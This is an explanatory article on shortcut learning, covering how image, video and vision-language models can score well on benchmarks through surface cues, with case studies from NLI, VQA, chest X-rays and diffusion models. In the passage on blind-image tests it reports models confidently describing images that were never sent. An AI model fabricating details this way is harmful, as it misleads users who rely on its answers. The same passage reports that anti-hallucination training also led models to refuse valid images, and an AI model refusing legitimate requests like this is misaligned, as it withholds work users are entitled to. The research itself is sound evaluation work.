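# Shortcut learning in generative models: when high benchmark scores reflect pattern matching instead of task logic

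## What is a shortcut, and how can a model score well by taking one?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning model learns a rule that gives right answers on the usual test questions but isn't the rule the test's designers wanted. The best-known illustration is Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out answers to arithmetic problems in front of German crowds in the early 1900s. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small, involuntary movements of the person asking. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

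Researchers now test image and video generators by giving them a maze or a half-filled Sudoku and grading the picture that comes back. A correct picture may mean that the model applied the puzzle's rule, or that it drew what usually goes with that kind of instruction, which happened to be correct. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether video generators understand the rules they appear to follow or exploit surface statistics.

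### Why an ordinary test misses a shortcut

The standard definition comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020). A shortcut is a decision rule that performs well on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. A decision rule is the relation between input and output that the model has learned.

They define a shortcut by elimination, starting from every possible rule. Most rules fail even on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on fresh examples of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. The rest also work on fresh examples, and these rules top leaderboards. This last group includes both shortcuts and the intended rule, which can be told apart only by testing the model under different conditions.

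In their toy experiment, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

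At least three rules solve the original version of this task: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels (the moons were smaller). An ordinary test cannot distinguish them. People usually make one by shuffling a pool of examples and splitting it into a training set and a test set, so any coincidences in the pool end up in both sets in about the same proportions. Collecting ten times as many test pictures from the same pool would not help, since the stars would still be at the top right. An out-of-distribution test does help, because its items differ systematically from the training data while the intended rule stays the same.

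Geirhos and colleagues point out that the network could not have inferred from its training pictures that shape was the intended rule, and that which rule counts as intended depends on the observer. People can therefore disagree about whether an unexpected method that really works is a shortcut. The model's design also affects which rules it can learn. A convolutional network could not have used position in this task because it applies the same filters everywhere in a picture.

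*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), on robots that act on spoken or written commands, expresses the same idea in symbols. Let T be the commanded task, U the visual information needed to carry it out, Z an irrelevant visual cue, and A the action. In training, T and Z go together, so their mutual information, I(T;Z), is above zero and the cue partly predicts the command. The intended policy chooses A from U and T, but the shortcut policy uses Z in place of T. As an invented example, suppose the table always had a red cloth when the command was "pick up the cup" and a blue one when it was "pick up the spoon". Asking for the spoon on the red cloth would then test whether the robot was following the command or the cue.

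### The systems

A text-to-image model takes a written prompt and returns a picture. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests more than twenty models, most of them text-to-image models such as Google's Nano Banana Pro, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro. One prompt calls for 23 dice that add up to 131. Nano Banana Pro did best of the text-to-image models, meeting every hard constraint on 23.9% of the prompts. A language model can also draw by writing a program that renders the picture. GPT-6 Astra reached 40.5% this way, but its pictures were less attractive.

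An image-editing model takes a picture and an instruction and returns a changed picture. Puzzle benchmarks often use this format because the puzzle can be the input picture. Video generators such as Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora produce a clip, and for puzzles they usually start from a still image, which is used as the first frame.

Unified models can both interpret and generate images. The open model Bagel, for example, has a mode that writes out some reasoning before editing. These categories overlap in commercial products. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) describes one system that generates, edits and animates images, and reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools.

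Vision-language models take in pictures but answer in text. Researchers test them and also use them as model judges to grade other models' pictures. A shortcut looks a little different for a model that answers in text. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) defines a non-visual shortcut as any pattern that makes the image redundant in a task meant to measure visual understanding. For example, a model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" from memorized appliance sizes without looking at the refrigerator. An image editor has to reproduce most of its input, so it can't ignore the image as completely. Its shortcut would appear in the small part of the picture that the puzzle's rule is supposed to determine.

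Geirhos and colleagues took most of their examples from classifiers, but their definition also applies to generators in at least one controlled case. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026) describes a model that generates the sound of an event from video of it. The model had perfect accuracy under training conditions. When the material's irrelevant appearance no longer matched the event, accuracy fell to 0.13, close to the chance level of 0.125, and the model produced the sound paired with that appearance in training. A version with an extra training term to block the shortcut stayed at 1.0, so the model was capable of the task.

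*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), by contrast, reports that classifiers built from generative models perform better than ordinary ones when the data shift. The proposed explanation is that a generator has to model the whole input, so it can't rely on one convenient cue alone. But this result is about image classification, so it doesn't settle how a generator behaves when the task is to draw the answer to a puzzle.

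### One test item from start to finish

*UniREditBench* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes tic-tac-toe among its image-editing tasks. A Python program draws the starting board, a 3×3 grid with coordinate labels, red blocks for O and blue blocks for X. It also draws the correct finished board and writes the instruction and a text description of the correct result.

O moves first, so it is O's turn when both players have the same number of blocks. When the task is to find the best move, the program chooses the first available option from a fixed list: win immediately, block the opponent's immediate win, create a double threat, block a double threat, or take the first empty cell in reading order. The model must change only the target cell and leave the grid and labels as they are.

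The model under test receives the starting board and the instruction, and returns a picture. Then GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, gives three marks from 1 to 5:

- *Instruction following*: does the output match the correct board and the text description? This counts for 50% of the total.
- *Visual consistency*: did everything else stay as it was? This is state preservation, and counts for 30%.
- *Visual quality*: is the picture clean and free of artifacts? This counts for 20%.

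On a sample of 200 items, the judge's instruction-following scores differed from those of human experts by an average of 0.67 points on a five-point scale, which is tolerable but imprecise.

Other benchmarks grade differently. In *ViGoR-Bench*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2026) have the judge give separate pass/fail verdicts on the final picture. The one that matters most here is reasoning success, which is whether the final picture matches the reference solution. Another is whether the model obeyed the rules along the way, such as not drawing a maze path through a wall. *TACIT Benchmark* (2026) does not use a judge. For its grid puzzles, a program samples the pixels at each cell, converts the colours to symbols and checks the result against the puzzle's constraints.

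Video versions need extra instructions to keep the scene still. The tic-tac-toe prompt in *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) describes a top-down board with a locked camera, where a single X appears in a strategic empty square and the existing marks stay unchanged. A grader can then treat the last frame like an edited image. Luo and colleagues do this by comparing the frame with a written description of the goal.

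### The arithmetic of a shortcut score

Suppose that grading is pass/fail and perfectly accurate. Pick a suspected shortcut and sort the test items into two piles: those where the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answer, and those where they give different answers. If p is the share of items in the agreeing pile, then

**score = p × (accuracy where they agree) + (1 − p) × (accuracy where they conflict)**

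This equation is a weighted average, so it holds for any model and any suspected shortcut. It is useful because benchmarks normally publish only the left-hand side.

Here is a hypothetical example. A benchmark has 100 tic-tac-toe boards. On each one the centre is empty, it is X's turn, and X has exactly one winning move. On 70 boards that move is the centre square. A model has learned to put an X in the centre whenever the instruction mentions winning, and it draws beautifully. It gets all 70 of those boards right and none of the other 30:

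0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 0% = 70%

So the model scores 70% without ever checking for three in a row.

A second hypothetical model finds the winning square every time but spoils three drawings in ten by smudging a mark or losing a grid line. It gets 70% of both the agreeing and the conflicting boards right, so it also scores 70%. This kind of failure is realistic, since Han, Huang and colleagues suggest that a model may reason correctly and still fail to draw the answer accurately. The two models would tie on the leaderboard, even though the first has no grasp of the game and the second plays it perfectly.

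Changing p makes the two models' scores differ. On a new set of boards where the centre wins only 20 times in 100, the first model falls to 20% and the second stays at 70%. The same happens with the stars and moons. Once position is unrelated to class, a position rule agrees with the shape rule about half the time, so its score drops to 50%, the same as guessing between two classes.

In the crossed tests in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, p is zero because the cue conflicts with the command in every item. The tests also measure the shortcut rate, which is the percentage of all crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task that the cue suggests. This rate helps to interpret a low score on conflicting items, which could result from the shortcut or from poor execution. The centre-playing model puts its X in the same wrong square on all 30 conflicting boards, so its shortcut rate is 100%.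 The clumsy drawer fails 9 of those boards because it makes a mess around the X, though the X is in the right square.

One practical difficulty is sample size. To keep costs down, Luo and colleagues use only 10 items for each of their 38 task types. If a shortcut gave the same answer as the rule on 70% of a task type's items, only three items could show that a model was using the shortcut.

The bigger difficulty is that p depends on which shortcut the tester has in mind. A third model might fill the gap in any line that already holds two marks. It would pass all 30 boards that caught the centre player, provided that O never had two in a row. But it still can't tell a winning move from a blocking one, and only boards where X and O both have two in a row would show this. Good accuracy on conflicting items rules out only the shortcut that the tester thought of.

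### What "understanding the task logic" means

A model understands the task logic to the extent that its outputs keep following the rule when the size, appearance and familiarity of the problem change. In tic-tac-toe, the board could grow to 5×5 with the winning condition spelled out, bottle caps and coins could replace X and O, or the position could be one that rarely appears in pictures of the game. This working definition avoids most of the argument about whether a model "really" understands tic-tac-toe. It concerns behaviour, is a matter of degree, and implies nothing about what, if anything, goes on inside the model beyond computation.

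It also leaves open what to assume before anyone has run such tests. Geirhos and colleagues adapt Morgan's Canon, a maxim from animal psychology, and advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning adequately explains the result. They add that neural networks certainly have the potential to solve complex challenges, but warn against confusing performance on a dataset with the underlying ability. For the model that scored 70% at tic-tac-toe, that means checking the 30 boards where the centre is the wrong move before concluding that it can play the game.

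## How have shortcuts inflated scores on other machine-learning benchmarks?

Researchers have been finding shortcuts in language and vision models for about a decade. They often used a blind test, in which they withheld the part of the input that the task seemed to need, and the models kept a surprisingly large share of their score. The older cases below involve models that nobody uses any more, but blind tests of models from 2025 and 2026 still produce high scores.

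### Labelling a pair of sentences after reading only one

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair *entailment* if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, *contradiction* if it makes it definitely false, and *neutral* if the hypothesis might be true. For SNLI and MultiNLI, the two big datasets of the 2010s, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

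Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. Each label describes a relation between the two sentences, so the classifier should do little better than always choosing the most common label, which would score 34.3% on SNLI and about 35% on MultiNLI. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI.

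The cue was the workers' wording. A quick way to contradict a caption is to add "no" or "nobody", or to write that somebody is sleeping, which rules out most activities. "Cat" also signaled contradiction, probably because so many of the original photos showed dogs. For entailment, workers replaced "dog" with "animal", and for neutral sentences they often added a purpose. The instructions may have suggested some of this wording, since the worked example included "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

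To find the telling words, the researchers computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

**PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]**

This value is zero if a word appears with a label as often as expected by chance, and positive if more often. Even the words most strongly associated with a label were fairly rare, so the 67% came from many small cues. Length was one of them. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral.

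The classifier's score shows that the cues existed. To see how much they mattered for proper models, which read both sentences, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into "Easy" items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and "Hard" items that it got wrong. One of the best models of the time, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones. The weighted average from the tic-tac-toe example gives its overall score:

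0.67 × 93.4% + 0.33 × 72.7% ≈ 86.6%

DIIN's published score was 86.5%, about 14 points higher than its 72.7% on the Hard items, where the hypothesis alone suggested the wrong label. The lower score is still far above guessing, so DIIN had learned something about how the two sentences relate. The Hard items might also be harder for unrelated reasons. Removing the Easy items doesn't leave a clean dataset, because if every contradiction containing "no" disappears, "no" becomes a sign of the other two labels.

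The problem went beyond these two datasets. In 2018, Adam Poliak and colleagues found that models given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten natural language inference datasets, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019).

### A test aimed at one suspected rule

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that a model would predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. This word-overlap rule often works. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". But "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words and doesn't entail that sentence. The MultiNLI training set had 2,158 examples that supported the rule and only 261 that contradicted it, so a model lost very little by adopting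 it.

The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. It tests whether models rely on word overlap or two narrower versions of that rule, each of which gives the right answer on half of its pairs. BERT, the strongest model tested, scored 84.1% on MultiNLI. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the correct answer was entailment. Among the remaining pairs, it scored 0% on those that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It did better on some other sentence types, reaching 39% on one kind of conjunction, but random guessing would have scored 50%.

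A model that is guessing should score near chance, so a score of 0% suggests that the model consistently applied a wrong rule. Crowd workers didn't show this pattern. They scored 76% on HANS overall, with 75% when the answer was entailment and 77% when it wasn't.

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to BERT's training data, about 8% as many as it originally had. BERT then did very well on HANS, while its MultiNLI score stayed about the same, at 84.4%. This suggests that the training data, more than any limit of BERT itself, caused its earlier poor performance on HANS. In a further experiment, they left some sentence types out of the added examples, including passives where the answer was entailment, and BERT scored 0% on those passives. The added examples still included many passives with the opposite answer, so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one,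 that a passive premise means "not entailed".

### Answering questions about pictures without the pictures

Visual question answering has the same weakness. In VQA, the first large dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading any further scored 87%. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) trace part of this to the question writers looking at the picture, since people mostly ask whether there is a clock tower when they can see one.

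To expose models that answer from the question alone, Goyal and colleagues showed workers a question, its answer and 24 pictures similar to the original, and asked them to pick one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Such a model gives the same answer for the original and the chosen picture, so it gets at least one wrong. The answers have to vary for each question, because if "yes" and "no" were only balanced across the whole dataset, a model could still learn that "Is there a clock" nearly always goes with "yes".

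They then used the new dataset to test models trained on the old one. The score of the 2016 VQA challenge winner fell from 60.36% to 54.22%, and the score of a model given only the question fell from 48.21% to 41.40%.

The question-only model scored four-fifths as much as the winner on the old test. Both models lost about the same number of points on the new test, so the gap between them barely changed, from 12.15 points to 12.82. The winner was already getting some information from the pictures on the old test. The new dataset isn't perfectly balanced, because for 22% of the questions workers couldn't find a suitable second picture among the 24. This helps to explain why the question-only model still scored 41%.

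### When the cue is in the picture or the answer options

In the best-known medical case, the cue was in the image, so withholding the image wouldn't have exposed the shortcut. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. On images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, the AUC fell to 0.815.

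In that first test, ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861, and a network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the images. To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates had inflated the score, the researchers picked subsets of the data in which both sources had the same rate. A network trained on those subsets did about as well on images from Indiana as on test images from the two training sources.

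RAVEN, from 2019, is closer to the puzzles that researchers now give to image generators. Each item is a 3×3 grid of shapes with the last panel missing, and the model has to work out the pattern and choose the missing panel from eight options. The designers made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right one. If the right answer is a large black triangle, the wrong options might include a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black square. Most of the options are large, most are black and most are triangles, so a model can find the answer without the grid by taking the most common value of each attribute.

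Sheng Hu, Yuqing Ma and colleagues (2021) showed that a network could learn this shortcut: seeing only the eight options, it scored over 90%, where chance is 12.5%. They then rebuilt the answer sets so that no option stood out in this way. The score from the options alone dropped to near chance, and the same network design, given the whole puzzle, fell from over 90% to under 50%. A generator that has to draw the missing panel gets no list of options, so it can't use this particular cue.

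### Describing pictures that nobody sent

Vision-language models have improved enormously since then. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them without any images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the nonexistent image more than 60% of the time. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it was a Texas plate, BYR 3342. Adding a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

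The researchers call this a mirage. In an ordinary hallucination, a model adds false details to a real input, but here there is no input.

They also ran four frontier models on six standard benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. This ratio somewhat overstates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. For example, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, and 43.8% (456 of 1,042 questions) without the images, a ratio of 71%. Random guessing would score 20%, and subtracting this from both scores lowers the ratio to 57%, which is still high for a model that can't see the images.

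In the most extreme case, Asadi and colleagues removed all the images from ReXVQA, a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, and trained a small text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of the questions and answers. The model took first place on the held-out test, ahead of every frontier model they compared it with, and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions.

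This experiment is a larger version of the SNLI one. The small model learned how the questions and options in this benchmark tend to go together, much as the hypothesis-only classifier learned what crowd workers write. The result shows that the text contains clues to the right answers, but not that the frontier models got their scores by using those clues, because they hadn't gone through the same training.

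### Guessing versus assuming an image

Asadi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1 without images under two prompts. The first was the normal benchmark prompt, which refers to the image as if it were there. The second added that the image had been removed and told the model to take its best guess. The available information was otherwise the same, but accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks with the second prompt. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy was higher with the normal prompt in 23 subjects, lower in 5 and the same in 2.

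The researchers interpret this as two modes of answering. In their view, a model told to guess answers conservatively, using only what it can work out from the question, while a model that assumes there is an image also draws on hidden regularities in the benchmark. Consistent with this, naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. However, the comparison with guessing covers only one model and one wording, and the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, which may account for some of the difference. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism inside the model.

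Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess the answers. Whatever the mechanism, this method will miss some of those questions.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation based on how these models learn. They prove that the best possible model that ignores images has a training loss only I(A;V|Q) higher than the best possible model overall, where I(A;V|Q) is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. In the old VQA dataset, "yes" was correct for 98% of questions starting "Is there a clock". Training on these questions therefore does little to reward using the image, which can reduce the loss by at most about 0.14 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the answers were split evenly.

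Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a missing or wrong image, so the model never learns to point out the problem. Ahmed and colleagues added such examples, with a refusal as the correct response. Across 15 training runs on ten base models, the mirage rate on blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But the training also led to refusals of valid images, at rates of 3.5% to 25% across four runs of one model.

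### How many questions need the image?

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) checked 23,250 questions from 18 widely used benchmarks by giving only the text of each question to five models from different companies and collecting eight answers from each. Average accuracy without images was 66.7% on AI2D, which is about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which has college-level exam questions. Sometimes the wording gives the answer away, and sometimes the model already knows the fact, such as the parts of a cell, which is a real ability but a different one from reading a diagram.

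They dropped every question with an average blind accuracy above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. This removed 9,465 questions, or 40.7% of the total.

The averaging matters because a single correct blind answer may be luck. Asadi and colleagues used a stricter filter on three benchmarks, removing any question that at least one of three models answered correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions. But if three models each guess at random from five options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of questions, so many of the removed questions may have been sound. Yuan and colleagues averaged 40 answers per question, so luck affects their figure much less.

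They then removed questions that were too easy or faulty, which left 7,262. The average score of the 27 models they tested fell by 20.3%, but the order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the old and new scores, where 1 means an identical order. Asadi and colleagues saw the ranking change on two of their three benchmarks, but they ranked only three models. The MMGist result suggests that a leaderboard can put models in roughly the right order even when all its scores are too high. Such a leaderboard may help someone choose between models, but it doesn't show whether any of them can read a diagram.

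### Covering up the evidence in an X-ray

A radiology report is longer and more open-ended than a multiple-choice answer, so in that respect it is more like a generated picture. In *SHOVIR*, Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) tested eight vision-language models that write reports from chest X-rays. They used two datasets that mark the location of each abnormality and covered selected regions to see how the reports changed.

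They distinguish two kinds of shortcut. In a direct shortcut, the model still reports a finding after the visual evidence for it is gone. In a contextual shortcut, the evidence is still visible, but the model gets worse at detecting the finding when other abnormalities, nearby or elsewhere, are covered. Reliance on shortcuts varied a lot across models and datasets. The models that wrote the best reports on unaltered images weren't necessarily the best at tying findings to the right place. The usual metrics miss this because they compare a report's wording or overall clinical correctness with a reference.

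In a similar test in *CheXthought* (2026), the model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking never reported an enlarged heart when the relevant region was blacked out, but it still reported a collapsed lung in 41.6% of cases and fluid around the lung in 75%. With no image at all, every model in the study reported abnormalities every time. The report generators that *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) uses for comparison also produced clinical observations from a completely black image.

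In these tests, a black rectangle may not hide every sign of a disease. A large build-up of fluid, for example, can leave signs outside the marked region. Diseases also occur together for medical reasons, so using one as evidence for another isn't always a mistake. Finally, a model may react to the rectangle itself, which it would rarely have seen in training. Covering an equally large area elsewhere in the image is a useful control for this.

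### What a blind test proves

If a model scores well without the image, the image wasn't needed for those questions. The model may still use the image when it has one, just as a doctor who could guess a diagnosis from a patient's age and symptoms might still look carefully at the X-ray.

A model that scores poorly when part of the input is removed may still rely on shortcuts. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the premises from MultiNLI and tested models trained on complete premise-hypothesis pairs. BERT scored 35.5% and RoBERTa 35.2%, the same as always giving the most common label. A simple classifier had reached about 53% from the hypotheses alone, so these low scores suggest that BERT and RoBERTa were not relying on the same cues. But the test could not detect shortcuts that need both sentences, such as the word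 overlap that McCoy and colleagues had already shown BERT to use.

A more direct check is to replace the image and see whether the answer changes. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) does this with yes/no questions about X-rays, keeping each question but swapping in another patient's X-ray. In one version, the new patient had the opposite label, so the right answer changed. The other version used a patient with the same label, to measure how often a model changes its answer merely because the picture is different. The table gives accuracy on all 2,548 questions and, for questions about whether a finding was present, how many initially correct answers changed.

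| System | Accuracy | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (never sees an image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

A model that read every X-ray correctly would have 0% in the third column and 100% in the fourth. LLaVA-Med receives the image but answers "yes" to everything. Mistral's answers change about equally often whether or not they should. The top three models use the image, but they keep roughly half of their originally correct answers when the evidence is reversed. A text-only model beats two of the models that receive the X-rays.

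The mix of questions can hide shortcuts. In one block of 452 questions, the finding was always present, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. The text-only model scored 91.8% on that block.

Blind tests on the same models would have been misleading in both directions. The swaps show that Qwen3-VL-32B does use the X-rays, but it kept 64.3% of its correct answers without any image, which might suggest that it barely uses them. Gemma-4-26B refused to answer any of the finding questions without an image, which is sensible and gives it a blind score of zero. However, it still kept 46.4% of its correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer.

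How much a model uses the image also depends on what else is in the prompt. *ModaLens* (2026) found that swapping the image changed 20.94% of a medical model's answers when the prompt contained only the image and the question, but 4.26% when it also included the written radiology report. Relying on the report is reasonable because it often contains the answer, but a benchmark that supplies both mostly tests how well the model reads the report.

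Testers can also swap the input image when evaluating image editors, which would have nothing to edit in a blind test. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a tester can keep the instruction the same and change the board so that a different square wins.

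## Why would an image or video generator learn familiar patterns instead of rules?

Many image and video generators are diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by removing noise. Training rewards the model for matching its training pictures, so learning a rule helps only if it improves the match. If a familiar visual pattern gives an equally good match, training does not favour the rule.

### The denoising loss

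Each training step starts with a picture y₀ and its condition X, which may be a caption, an input image or both. The training program picks a random noise level t, draws random noise ε, and mixes the noise into the picture:

**y_t = √ᾱ_t × y₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε**

When ᾱ_t is close to 1 the picture is almost clean, and when it is close to 0 almost nothing but noise remains. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the condition, and predicts the noise. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, write the loss as the average squared error of this prediction:

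**L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(y_t, t, X)‖²**

Anyone who knows the noise can work out the clean picture from the equation above, so predicting one amounts to predicting the other. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

Now go back to tic-tac-toe. Suppose, hypothetically, that 98% of the training pictures captioned "X wins" have the winning X in the centre. One network has learned to find the winning square, and another always expects the centre. On those 98% they make the same predictions and have the same loss. If p is the share of pictures on which they agree, and D is the shortcut's average extra error on the others, then

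**L(shortcut) − L(rule) = (1 − p) × D**

D is also small. If an X covers 3% of the picture, putting it in the wrong square makes about 6% of the pixels wrong, 3% where the X is missing and 3% where it shouldn't be. Over the whole training set, that is 0.02 × 0.06, or about one pixel in 800. At low noise levels the shortcut adds even less to the loss, because the correct X is still visible through the noise and the network can keep it. If p is 1, the two losses are identical, and which solution the network learns depends on other things, such as its architecture.

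A perfect learner with enough varied data would still learn the rule, because the rule also accounts for the remaining 2% of pictures and so lowers the loss slightly. But a network has very little to gain from learning the rule when a common layout already accounts for nearly every picture.

Sakurai and Yamanishi address a related problem, in which two parts of the condition are correlated in the training data. They give rare combinations more weight. Suppose half of all training boards require a blocking move, but only 10% of the wooden boards do. A wooden board that requires a blocking move would then count 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 times as much as an ordinary example. This method works only if someone has identified the cue and recorded it for every picture. It also can't help if no wooden board requires a block, because there is no example to weight.

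### Rough rules and exact ones

In *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, Han, Han and colleagues (2025) trained small diffusion models on simple pictures that all followed a rule. In one task, each picture showed a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. The rough rule was that the sun and the shadow are on opposite sides of the pole. The exact rule was that the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow lie on a straight line, which fixes the shadow's length.

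The researchers generated 2,000 pictures for each of four such tasks. Between a quarter and two-fifths were unusable because an element was missing. Only one of the rest broke a rough rule, but the pictures followed the exact rules much less closely. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, the training pictures scored close to 1, while the generated pictures scored between 0.57 and 0.85. In the shadow task, only 10 pictures had the right proportions to within 1%. That is a strict standard for pictures 32 pixels wide, since one pixel is 3% of the width, but larger pictures, more data and newer architectures gave similar results.

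Success on the rough rules is less impressive than it looks because no training picture had the sun and shadow on the same side. A model could therefore put them on opposite sides just by imitating those pictures. Only a test of the exact rule can show whether a model has learned how shadows work or just how they look in pictures.

Han and colleagues also prove that a simplified two-layer network can't learn such an exact rule from the denoising loss. Their network predicts each patch of the picture from that patch alone, but the rule links two patches, so the network can't coordinate them. Real generators do let distant parts of a picture affect each other, so the experiments, which used ordinary architectures, are better evidence than the proof.

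### How guidance strengthens common patterns

Most diffusion systems also use classifier-free guidance when generating. *Generative Models* (2026) traces this technique to Ho and Salimans in 2022 and lists OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion among the systems that adopted it. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the condition and one without it, and the system exaggerates the difference:

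**ε̂ = ε(without X) + ω × [ε(with X) − ε(without X)]**

When ω = 1, this is the ordinary conditional prediction. A larger ω pushes the picture further towards whatever distinguishes this prompt from no prompt.

*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes the result as roughly a sharpened version of the model's distribution, concentrated on the dominant kinds of picture for the prompt. In this approximation, the weight of a layout is

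**p(layout)^(1−ω) × p(layout | prompt)^ω**

Suppose a hypothetical model puts the winning X in the centre 70% of the time and in a corner 30% of the time, but the two layouts are equally common without the prompt. With ω = 3, the centre's share rises to 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%. With ω = 5, it is almost 99%. If the layouts were also split 70 to 30 without the prompt, guidance would not change the split. So guidance strengthens layouts that are especially typical of the prompt, rather than whichever layouts are most common.

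Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, explain how this happens during generation. They analyse a simplified case in which a prompt has several possible layouts, some commoner than others, and divide the process into three stages:

1. At first there is so much noise that the model can only aim for an average of the layouts, weighted by how common they are. Guidance speeds up this movement and exaggerates it.
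2. As the noise falls, the picture settles into one layout. Guidance doesn't abolish the rarer layouts, but by now it has moved most pictures to where the dominant one attracts them.
3. Near the end, guidance pulls pictures with the same layout closer together, so they also share fine details.

For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong guidance in the early steps produced mostly bathrooms with large windows and cool colours, while weak early guidance produced more varied rooms. The timing of guidance seems to matter more than its overall strength. Raising the guidance strength ω from 3 to 9 throughout barely changed the measured diversity (1.07 and 1.08), whereas a weak-strong-weak schedule reached 1.22 at the higher setting.

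These were ordinary prompts with many acceptable answers. For a puzzle with one right answer, losing variety is harmless if the model still produces that answer. Guidance amplifies what the model has already learned, so it could strengthen either a correct rule or a shortcut.

### Copying the nearest training case

The best-controlled evidence about what video generators learn comes from Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated videos of simple shapes, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. In the simplest videos, a ball moves sideways at a constant speed. The model receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generates the rest.

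At speeds and sizes within the training range, the largest model tested in every scenario had an average velocity error of 0.012. This is nearly perfect, since the simulator's own videos have an error of 0.010 when measured the same way. Outside the range, the model's error was 0.427. More training data didn't reliably help. A medium-sized model's error outside the range was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million. A model larger than both of these was no better. The researchers saw the same contrast between errors inside and outside the range with colliding balls and with balls falling under gravity.

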